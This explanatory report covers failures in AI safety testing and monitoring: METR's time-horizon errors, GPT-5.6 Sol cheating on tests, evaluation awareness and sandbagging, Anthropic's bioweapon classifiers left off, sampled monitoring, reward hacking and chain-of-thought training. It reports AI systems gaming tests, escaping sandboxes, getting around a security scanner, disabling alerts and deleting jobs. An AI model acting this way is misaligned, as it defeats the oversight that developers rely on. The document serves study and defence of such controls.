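Suppose a developer treats a score of 60 on a 100-task test as a sign that a model may have crossed a capability threshold, but nobody has noticed that 30 of the tasks reject every correct answer. A model that solves 80 per cent of the sound tasks scores 0.8 × 70 = 56, which is below 60, although it would have scored 80 if all the tasks were sound.

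If a share *b* of the tasks rejects every answer, a model with a true success rate of *a* scores *a*(1 − *b*). If *b* is 30 per cent, the model needs a true success rate of 60/70, or about 86 per cent, to score 60. Once *b* reaches 40 per cent, no model can score above 60.

The error reverses if the broken tasks accept any answer. The same model would then score 56 + 30 = 86, and a model that solves only 43 per cent of the sound tasks would reach the threshold. If half of the broken tasks reject every answer and half accept every answer, the score is 56 + 15 = 71. A developer that knows 30 per cent of a test is broken therefore can't correct the score until it knows whether each broken task accepts or rejects every answer.

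For a developer that wants to avoid releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, a score that is too low is worse than one that is too high, because it may end the inquiry. When a score is too high, staff look more closely or add protection that the model didn't need, which takes money and time. OpenAI acknowledges that flawed evaluations can distort safety cases and that it uses such results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, but neither of its audits identifies a decision that would have gone differently.

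### Errors in scoring and statistics

Even when a benchmark's tasks are sound, the program that scores the answers can fail. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) lists mistakes its authors made while checking other people's benchmarks. One of their tests measured whether a model consistently labeled statements as toxic or harmless when their wording or format changed. The scoring program compared the probabilities of two possible answers, but it had access only to the model's 50 most likely next words, and on most items neither answer was among them. The program then defaulted to the more common label every time, so the measured effect of changing the format or meaning was exactly zero, which looked like perfect consistency. The paper calls for every repair to a scoring program to come with a test that fails if the bug is present.

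Checking a test's reference answers doesn't reveal an error if the check makes the same mistake as the process that produced them, because both can then arrive at the same wrong answer. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of tests in which a model has to apply written rules, found errors of this kind.

METR's time horizon shows how a small statistical choice can change a widely quoted number. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR gives each model about 230 tasks, most of them several times, and fits a curve to the results:

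*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* is the steepness of the curve. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half.

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software chose each curve by how well it fitted the results, minus a penalty of *β*² that grew with the curve's steepness. Statisticians often add such penalties to stop a curve from following noise too closely, but METR (2026) concluded that this one was a mistake. It made every curve a little too flat, which matters most for strong models. They pass most of the tasks, so their curves drop to 50 per cent near the longest tasks in the set, and a flatter curve reaches that point at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR announced the error itself and published an explanation, which doesn't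 say who first noticed it.

A main contributor to the original time-horizon paper, writing for METR (2026), estimated that time horizons grew about sixfold in nine months. At that pace, a 20 per cent difference amounts to roughly five weeks of progress. Other sources of uncertainty are larger. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. The human completion times are also uncertain, because METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

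A model's estimated time horizon can also fall when its results improve. Opus 4.6 failed a few tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When METR replaced those failures with successes, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the failures had been flattening the curve used to estimate it. Most of METR's alternative methods gave recent models shorter time horizons than its standard method did, but the estimates stayed within the standard method's published margins of error, which often span a factor of two in each direction.

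### Cheating and the three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and endorsed none of them. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some runs, the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers instead of solving the task.

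| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

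An invented example shows where the gap comes from. A model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take a person 10 hours. It solves 50 honestly, fails 15 honestly and cheats on 35. Rearranging METR's formula gives *h* = *t* × (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(1/*β*). The example holds *β* at 0.6, about the value that METR's figures imply for Opus 4.6.

- If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 50 per cent and the time horizon is 10 hours.
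- If the 35 attempts don't count at all, the rate is 50 out of 65, or 77 per cent, and the time horizon is about 74 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, the rate is 85 per cent and the time horizon is about 180 hours.

The success rate rises by a factor of 1.7, but the time horizon rises by a factor of 18 because the curve is so shallow. A task must be much longer to bring the success rate down from 85 to 50 per cent. METR has no tasks over 30 hours, so time horizons of 70 or 270 hours are extrapolated far beyond the data. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that even values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

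None of the three treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success treats finding the answer key as equivalent to solving the task. Discarding the attempts can overstate the model's ability, because it may cheat mainly on tasks that it finds hard, leaving the easier ones to determine its score. In METR's case, discarding them also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

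All three values depend on METR catching the cheating. METR searches the runs automatically and by hand, and several people review the suspicious ones before changing a score. Any cheating they miss still counts as success, which would make even the 11.3 hours too high. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a different prompt could have produced a different result.

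### Models that recognise a test

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that AI systems are typically aware when someone is testing them and behave better when they are aware of it. This evaluation awareness makes good behaviour scores less reassuring. Tests can also understate how well a model behaves, since OpenAI's findings on warnings show some models doing better in real use than in tests. METR is considering highly realistic simulations as a remedy but isn't sure that anyone can make them realistic enough.

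A model might deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, in which case a score under the threshold would understate what it can do. METR has improved the monitors it uses to detect deliberate underperformance and cheating. Under OpenAI's framework, a finding of deliberate underperformance wouldn't block a release the way a High rating can. Both organisations rely partly on reading the model's reasoning, which becomes less useful if newer models get better at evading such monitoring, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in some tests.

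METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning a good deal about the test environment. It still took some comfort from the model's open cheating, because OpenAI had detected similar behaviour internally and shared the incidents. METR argued that if OpenAI can catch this behaviour, it would probably also catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR would be more concerned if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to hide it.

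This argument has some merit, but it leaves little use for behaviour scores. Frequent misbehaviour suggests a problem with the model but also that the monitoring is working, while a clean record might mean that the model is safe or that the monitoring has failed. METR accepts that a conventional test before release can't distinguish between these two explanations for a clean record, and that doing so would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

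### What does a threshold decision rest on without a reliable test?

In November 2025, METR judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed little risk of automating AI research or of replicating by itself. METR supported this judgment with a measured time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes (probably between 75 and 350 minutes), which was in line with the existing trend. Seven months later, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It could not use the time horizon this time, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, both of which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

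Saturation had been making test scores harder to interpret for some time. A test is saturated when the best models pass nearly all of it, so it can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. In early 2026, METR described its tasks as nearly saturated. A low score on a sound test is good evidence that a model lacks an ability, provided the model was trying. A near-perfect score doesn't provide that evidence, but it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous either, because the test may be easier than the real task. Developers must then rely on harder tests, if they exist, and on the judgement of people who know the model.

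OpenAI has reasons to want the "holistic judgment" that its framework calls for. Judgment can allow for a broken task or a suspicious result. A rule that automatically imposed restrictions at a score of 60 would carry every error in the test into the decision. Tests also tend to be tidier than real work. METR's tests have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks and when people grade the whole result.

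The objection to relying on judgement is that outsiders can hardly check it, whereas they can check a score against a rule, and that the company making the judgement wants to release the model. Several experts can also make the same mistake, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, where three experts approved each problem, and FrontierMath, where mathematicians approved the problems. Reasoning from the trend could miss a model that departs from it, even though capability thresholds exist partly to catch such models. METR's record of the trend was also incomplete when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, because its tracker had no values for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3.

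METR was probably right about GPT-5.6 Sol, since a model that could fully automate AI research would probably stand out on other measures. But outsiders have to take much of that on trust, because METR's report doesn't include the scores OpenAI shared. OpenAI could make such judgements easier to check by publishing the evidence behind them and stating beforehand what result would change its mind. It could also require the safeguards for a threshold whenever the tests can't rule out that a model has crossed it. The burden of an unreliable test would then fall on the developer, which is in the best position to fix it.

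## How can a safeguard or monitor be missing without anyone noticing?

Even when a developer correctly decides that a model needs a safeguard, the safeguard may not be running. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the company's models and rate the answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026 in its *Risk Report*, a periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose.

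### Why nobody saw the gap

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a flag that Anthropic intended only for internal use switched off the blocking, so a contractor who asked for dangerous help could get an answer. The flag also switched off the logging, so reviewers received no record of such requests. Somebody would have had to go back to the raw transcripts to find one, and nobody had a reason to.

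User complaints revealed the faults in GPT-4o and Claude Code. When a classifier is missing, users have no reason to complain. They even benefit, because the classifier would occasionally have blocked a harmless question, such as one about toxins in food.

Anthropic had planned for the possibility that a single safeguard would fail. In October 2024, it described four layers of protection to accompany its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023): access controls, classifiers that act immediately, slower monitoring afterwards, and detection of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions. Each layer was meant to catch some of what the others missed. But on the feedback platforms, one flag disabled both the blocking and the review that should have followed it.

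The controls on access failed too. The 2024 plan allowed looser safeguards for some partners if Anthropic vetted them more thoroughly. In May 2025, Anthropic said it manually vetted the users it exempted from these classifiers, checking that their organisations were legitimate and handled information securely. The contractors got the same exemption without that vetting. Their only screening came from the outside vendors that supplied them, and many of those vendors could not have stopped even the less capable attackers Anthropic plans for. The company concedes that before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job at a vendor as a red-teamer, someone who tests a model by trying to make it misbehave.

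The Next Web doesn't explain how Anthropic found the gap. In the month the gap closed, an outside tip alerted the company to another problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. The investigation of that problem may also have exposed the missing classifiers, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

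The stolen key also shows that a fast response helps little when detection is slow. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no blocking classifiers for biology.

### What the later review found

Anthropic had kept transcripts, so it could look for misuse afterwards. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the eleven months, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, which used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read all of the remaining 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations contained information with both harmless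 and harmful uses.

This is reassuring about ordinary contractors. It is weaker evidence about the red-teamers, because a dangerous request from a red-teamer looks like part of the job. If five of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts had been genuine attempts at misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two times in three. The review also depended on Sonnet 5 to flag harmful conversations, and any it missed would probably have gone unread.

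Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and, it argues, a model substantially helps a would-be attacker only over weeks of repeated use. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that long use is more dangerous but points out that an attacker may be stuck on one problem that a single conversation could solve. The review can't settle this disagreement, but it is less pressing in this case because staff found no clear misuse in the transcripts they read.

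Anthropic was more worried that the gap implied an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues" that it didn't know about. It now admits that its February *Risk Report* (2026), published while the classifiers were still off, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The company has since raised its rating of the risk that known biological and chemical weapons posed in February from "very low" to "low". The earlier rating had relied partly on safeguards that were missing from those platforms.

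The same August report also raises the risk of misalignment, the danger that a model itself acts against its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low", but for a different reason. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes this change to recent cybersecurity incidents.

### How much a gap in coverage matters

Suppose a classifier catches 99 per cent of the violations it examines but runs on only 90 per cent of traffic. If violations are spread evenly across traffic, it catches 0.99 × 0.90 = 89.1 per cent of them and misses 10.9 per cent. Of those 10.9 percentage points, 10 come from traffic it never examined and 0.9 from its mistakes.

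In general, if *a* is the share of violations that the classifier catches where it runs and *c* is its coverage, the share it misses is:

1 − *ac* = (1 − *c*) + *c*(1 − *a*)

Making a classifier more accurate doesn't help with traffic it never checks. A classifier that is 99 per cent accurate but covers only 90 per cent of traffic misses 10.9 per cent of what it should catch. Raising its accuracy to 99.9 per cent lowers that to 10.1 per cent, while raising its coverage to 99 per cent, with accuracy unchanged, lowers it to 2 per cent. A second layer helps little if it has the same gap. If the developer adds an equally accurate classifier that makes unrelated mistakes, but one setting switches off both on the same tenth of traffic, the two together still miss 10 per cent.

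A developer can easily overlook conversations that a classifier never examined, because it usually measures the classifier's accuracy only on those it did examine. If that accuracy were 99 per cent, the developer could get the same figure whether the classifier had examined 90 per cent of all conversations or 50 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that people misuse all routes equally. If half of all violations came through the uncovered tenth of traffic, the same classifier would miss 50.5 per cent of them. An attacker can't seek out a gap that nobody knows about, but a contractor could discover one by asking a prohibited question and getting an answer.

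### Monitoring only a sample

Some gaps are deliberate. Anthropic monitors much of its own staff's use of its models after the fact, with one monitor that reads only the model's output and another that also reads the prompt. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which borrows the title of the document it discusses, lists how much they cover:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
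|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | Output only | All |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Potentially consequential actions by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other programmatic traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

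The second monitor also examines anything the first one flags. These rates cover most but not all internal users, and Anthropic excludes some uses unrelated to coding.

A monitor that checks a random 25 per cent of actions has a more than 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of 11 harmful ones. If it checks only 0.2 per cent, there would have to be about 1,500 harmful actions for a 95 per cent chance of catching one. Sampling a small share of actions can therefore reveal repeated misbehaviour, but it will almost certainly miss a single serious act. According to the blog post, the cybersecurity incidents behind the higher misalignment rating all occurred on traffic that Anthropic sampled at 0.2 per cent.

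Problems that a monitor flags may also never reach a person, because a second stage filters out suspected false alarms before researchers read about 50 agent runs a week. According to thezvi, this stage reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine problems. If a monitor samples a quarter of actions, flags 90 per cent of the harmful ones among those and passes them to a filter that keeps half, about 11 per cent of all harmful actions reach a person.

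Anthropic argues that a model pursuing a catastrophic plan would have to think about it so much that monitors would catch it at least once. That is plausible for a long project on well-monitored traffic, but much less so where monitors sample only 0.2 per cent of traffic. At that rate, the model would have to take nearly 350 visible steps before there was a 50 per cent chance that the monitor had sampled one.

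Some activity at Anthropic had no monitoring. One employee, whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored after the fact, gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents that could act without asking permission and were also unmonitored. Staff found out when one of these agents deleted many other jobs running on the computers. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a monitoring record. The company has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping permission checks. Its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of such computers.

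### Checking actions one at a time

A monitor can also examine everything a model does and still miss the problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved the well-known Erdős unit distance conjecture in mathematics. It often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models tended to stop and return to the user. During limited internal use, it misbehaved in ways that the tests before deployment had not captured.

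In one internal test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them to GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and posted its work publicly. In another case, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked the first attempt, and the model found a way around it. The model stated what it was doing to the user and in its chain of thought.

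OpenAI's controls mostly judged individual actions. They blocked prohibited actions and asked the user to approve sensitive ones, but a series of acceptable actions could lead to a result nobody would have approved.

A whole sequence of steps contains more information than any single step. Suppose one run in 10,000 involves an attempt to get around a restriction, and a certain odd step is twice as common in those runs as in ordinary ones. After that step appears once, the chance of such an attempt is about 1 in 5,000, which is too low to justify stopping the work. Ten different steps of this kind, if they occur independently, multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024. This raises the chance to about 9 per cent, which is high enough for someone to review the run.

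OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes:

- It turned the incidents into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember instructions over long runs.
- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it and alert the user.

OpenAI checked the new monitor by rerunning a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model explored its user's computers and tried to reach some belonging to other employees, without a good reason.

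OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because OpenAI gave no detection rate and replaying known incidents doesn't test a monitor on new ones. The user can also continue after an alert, which limits the damage from false alarms but leaves the decision to someone who wants the task finished. OpenAI describes the monitor only for internal use of this model, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face that same month were taking a cybersecurity test.

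Anthropic has a similar problem with customers, because a cyberattack can consist of many requests that each look harmless. It has caught several attacks only by comparing requests over time, and it plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days to make this easier. This would mean some loss of privacy for customers whose current agreements say Anthropic keeps none of their data.

A monitor that covers an agent's whole run is no use if the agent can switch it off. An OpenAI agent disabled security alerts after misreading an instruction, which shows that this risk is real. Business Standard reported that in October 2026 OpenAI described testing its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to evade or disable them. Business Standard doesn't report how many of those attempts the monitors caught.

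### How to find a silent gap

The most direct way to find a missing safeguard is to send a harmless imitation of a prohibited request through each route and check that the classifier blocks it and that the alert reaches a reviewer. One such request from a contractor's account could have exposed Anthropic's gap in May 2025. Partial gaps take more tests to find. If the classifier fails to run on 1 per cent of requests, staff need about 300 tests for a 95 per cent chance of finding the gap.

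Staff can also compare activity logs with monitor logs. On the feedback platforms, they would have found about 133 million exchanges in the activity logs and none in the monitor logs. The comparison also works when a monitor checks only a sample of traffic. If it checks 0.2 per cent of a million requests, it should record about 2,000, so a count of 1,200 would mean that something was wrong. The activity count has to come from a system that the same fault can't disable, such as billing records.

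A third method is an alarm for missing data, which goes off when expected records do not arrive. Sonnet 5 later flagged more than a thousand transcripts from the period of the gap, so a working classifier would probably have produced alerts at a low but steady rate. An alarm triggered by a sudden drop would not have gone off, because this route had never produced any alerts. Staff would have had to set an expected number of alerts when the classifiers were introduced.

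All three methods require somebody to know the route exists. A developer can keep a list of every way to reach its models and name a person responsible for the safeguards on each. That person would also approve exemptions and give them an end date, so a flag meant for internal testing couldn't remain on contractor traffic indefinitely. The other checks are still necessary because this person may confirm out of habit that everything is fine.

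Developers report using some of these methods, or parts of them. OpenAI's replays and simulated incidents are close to planted test cases, but they mainly test whether a monitor detects the misbehaviour it is given, not whether it is running on every route. Anthropic let a METR employee spend three weeks attacking its internal monitoring in February and March 2026. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. Anthropic considered none as severe as the ones it already knew about, but this offers limited reassurance because there are still simple ways to disable the monitoring.

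A report can also overstate how much of a monitoring system was tested. Anthropic released its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) in April and corrected it three days later to say that red-teaming had covered one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system.

Log comparison is partly in place and partly planned. OpenAI now reports which kinds of internal traffic its monitors cover, which it could not do reliably without some measure of the total. Anthropic intends to collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and have AI search them for problems, a goal it calls "eyes on everything". It plans to do this before its models can speed up AI research enough to cross its threshold. Thezvi judges that Anthropic is still far from this goal.

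Neither OpenAI's account of its long-running model nor The Next Web's account of the classifier gap mentions named owners or alarms for missing data. Thezvi proposes a further precaution, giving every output at least a small random chance of review, however harmless it seems. A developer that did this would expect some records from every route, so a route with none would stand out.

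## What goes wrong in the checks on training?

A monitor can catch misbehaviour only after it has started, so developers also check the training to avoid teaching a model to misbehave. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed failures in these checks. Faulty training environments had rewarded models for cheating, and some scoring programs had read the models' chains of thought, which makes that reasoning less reliable as evidence later.

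### How a faulty environment teaches cheating

Anthropic illustrates the problem with a boat-racing video game that rewards players for reaching checkpoints along the course. An AI trained on the game learned to circle the checkpoints endlessly because this scored more than finishing the race.

Language models can exploit a faulty score in the same way when they write code or fill in spreadsheets, and training then makes the cheating more common. In a simplified picture, each round of training multiplies the odds of cheating by the ratio of the two average rewards. After *n* rounds:

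odds of cheating = starting odds × (*c*/*h*)^*n*

Here *c* is the average reward for cheating and *h* is the average reward for honest work. Suppose the model cheats in 1 per cent of attempts, cheating always earns full marks, and honest work succeeds one time in five. The odds of cheating then rise fivefold per round, and the share of attempts that involve cheating goes from 1 per cent to 5, 20, 56 and 86 per cent over four rounds. If honest work succeeded four times in five, it would take about 21 rounds for cheating to reach half of all attempts.

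Real training is less tidy than this, but the pattern explains why a loophole does the most damage in tasks that are hard for the model. The worst case is a task that nobody can solve as intended. Honest attempts then get no reward, so cheating is the only behaviour that training can reinforce.

Anthropic reviews environments for faults before training and monitors the model's attempts in them during training. The review caught numerous faults in the environments for Mythos Preview but missed others. Anthropic has not measured how well the review works. A separate search for environments that might reward seeking power found nothing concerning.

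Anthropic did measure how well a key component of the monitoring worked. The component detected about 90 per cent of a set of known reward hacks often enough to rate them as severe problems. It was unreliable at detecting when a model completed only the part of a task that counted towards the score. It also missed one hack because the model had been told the shortcut was allowed. This permission came from another safeguard, inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that a particular shortcut is allowed so that it doesn't learn a general habit of breaking rules.

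### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

Anthropic noticed only late in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training that the model tended to reward hack. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company has since been building tools to catch such behaviour, from a handful of classifiers at first to an automated review of every environment.

In February 2026, Anthropic staff noticed Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training environments mentioned a reviewer, but the model had begun writing these notes even in tasks that didn't. It was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers to its answers. Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning, returned to a copy of the model saved before it learned these habits, and changed the environments.

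The checks worked, because staff noticed the problem in time and had an earlier copy of the model to roll back to. But the case also shows how hard it is to judge a training environment by itself. The problem appeared in how the model applied what it had learned to other settings, even though mentioning a reviewer in a prompt is fairly harmless and rewarding honesty sounds like a good idea.

By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. Staff had to decide what to do with each one the automated review flagged, and faults were arriving faster than they could filter or fix them. Anthropic also discovered that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of its training runs. While tracing this to several misconfigurations, it found other problems in code that had grown messy.

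In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. One group rebuilt the underlying software so that every environment and reward now has to follow an agreed specification, while the people responsible for individual environments tested and repaired them. Anthropic also rebuilt the review process, and every repaired environment had to pass it again before returning to training.

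During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in its production mix for faults that included reward hacks, broken tasks and misconfigurations. Anthropic doesn't break the figure down by fault, which matters because a task with a loophole teaches the model to cheat, while a task that crashes may teach it nothing. These environments were already in production, so the earlier process had either passed them or failed to deal with them. The freeze also came too late for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already finished training.

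Some faulty environments stayed in training for longer because human reviewers dismissed correct flags as false alarms. If a monitor flagged 90 per cent of faulty environments and reviewers wrongly dismissed a tenth of those flags, the share left in training would nearly double, from 10 to 19 per cent. Anthropic has not published the actual rate of wrong dismissals. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and wants the owners of environments to help make the flags more precise, which should also give reviewers fewer false alarms to check.

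After Claude models broke into outside systems during safety tests, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and added a classifier to detect escape attempts. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still held up waiting for human review.

### Training on the chain of thought

Suppose a model writes in its reasoning that it can't solve a task and will fake the result. If the program that scores the attempt can read this, it will probably give a low mark. The model can score higher next time by not faking the result, or by faking it without mentioning this in its reasoning. Training rewards either change, and a monitor that later reads reasoning with no mention of faking can't tell which change the model has learned.

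Training on the chain of thought puts at risk developers' best way to see what a model is doing. METR concluded in June 2026 that monitoring the reasoning of the most advanced models was likely to work, because the models relied on reasoning in natural language for hard tasks.

Anthropic reported that a technical error had let reward code read the chain of thought in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, or attempts at a task. The error affected office work, tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and mathematics environments, and it also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning but considers it plausible that it affected the model's ability to keep secrets. In a test where a model has to complete a hidden side task without giving itself away,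 Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8 per cent of attempts with long reasoning, compared with roughly zero for earlier models.

Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, lists earlier cases in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). A separate error exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning to the scoring process in fewer than 0.01 per cent of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning was also visible to the scoring process, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this.

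Redwood argues that the larger error should have been easy to find. If the reward code receives the reasoning in 8 per cent of episodes, a person who inspects 100 random inputs to that code will miss the problem only about once in 4,000 tries. The same inspection would have at most a 1 per cent chance of finding the smaller error. To find the smaller one, staff could change only the reasoning in many episodes and see whether the score changes. Redwood guesses that a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build, though it admits it is speculating about Anthropic's internal workings. It also points out that Anthropic's risk reports did not rely heavily on reading the chain of thought, so protecting it was not a top priority.

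The same article praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI then built a system to detect this kind of training, used it to check past runs, and found that it had made the mistake too. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of attempts.

OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably small. Letting the grader see the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the marks it gave, and OpenAI's monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can read its models, stayed about constant through the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and got the same monitorability score, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

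Redwood's reviewer called this evidence moderately strong in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* and said it removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern about releasing the affected models. The remaining concern is that the training may have had a narrow effect. For example, if the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1 per cent of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only then, the model could learn to stop mentioning it while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. The overall monitorability score wouldn't change. The reviewer thought there was perhaps a 3 per cent chance that the training had suppressed something of this kind.

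A small share of a very large training run can still be a lot of training. Redwood roughly guesses that the whole run involved ten trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process. If the reasoning changed the mark in 1 per cent of the affected attempts, that 1 per cent would amount to 1.5 billion tokens. In OpenAI's experiments, comparable or larger amounts of training pressure did not change several features of a model's reasoning. Redwood found these results compelling for those features, but a rare admission of bad intentions may respond differently.

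A model with this kind of training may also remain fairly easy to catch misbehaving. Redwood thinks the training mostly changes what a model writes down, and does little to help it carry out a complicated plan without writing. The greater harm may be that researchers would no longer see early signs of something wrong with the model's aims. Later models could also learn to leave such signs out of their writing, because developers train them partly on the outputs of earlier ones.

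### Anthropic's experiment with 80 hackable environments

Anthropic wanted to find out what its checks were preventing, so it trained a model of its large Opus class on 80 real environments with known loopholes. Models had exploited the loopholes in some of these environments during at least one actual training run, and quality reviewers had found the loopholes in the others.

Anthropic then put the model into simulated scenarios, some of which drew on the attack on Hugging Face and on an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute. Another language model made up the result of every action, so the actions had no real effects. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems inside and outside the company. It was willing to tamper with its own reward, to give advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and to try repeatedly to get around safety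 monitoring so that it could cheat.

For comparison, Anthropic ran the cybersecurity scenarios on a copy of the model from before the extra training and on several of its public models. None misbehaved as badly. Since the earlier copy was otherwise identical, the extra training must have caused the worse behavior.

That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loopholes, however, because the trained model had also had more practice at chasing high scores in general. A third copy, trained on repaired versions of the same 80 environments, would separate the two effects. Loopholes were also much more common than in ordinary training, where more than 10 per cent of environments had some kind of fault and only some of those faults rewarded cheating. The result is good evidence that heavy exposure to loopholes can produce dangerous behaviour, but much weaker evidence about what happens when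 only a few per cent of environments contain them.

Anthropic found in 2025 that models which learned to reward hack in its own training environments also became misaligned in unrelated ways, but research elsewhere has had mixed results. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK's AI Security Institute, only partly reproduced the effect outside Anthropic's systems. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes training Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a large set of hackable coding environments, where they learned to cheat without becoming egregiously misaligned. How much reward hacking leads to other misalignment may therefore depend on the model and the kind of environment.

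### OpenAI's rewards for probing

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company searched the reasoning that the models involved had produced during ordinary training runs. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes several cases in which the model had earned a reward by accessing places it was not supposed to access.

Two agents received a positive reward after getting around limits in their tasks. One had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original and copied it exactly. The other had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, gave itself administrator privileges and used them to change the time.

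Cheating increased over the training runs that led to the attack, and so did out-of-bounds probing in at least one of them. Agents communicated without permission at a fairly steady rate overall, but the more serious cases, such as passing data to one another, rose sharply. Most of the cheating was mild, such as looking up an answer on a public website. OpenAI notes that a shortcut is sometimes what a user wants, which makes it hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from cheating in training.

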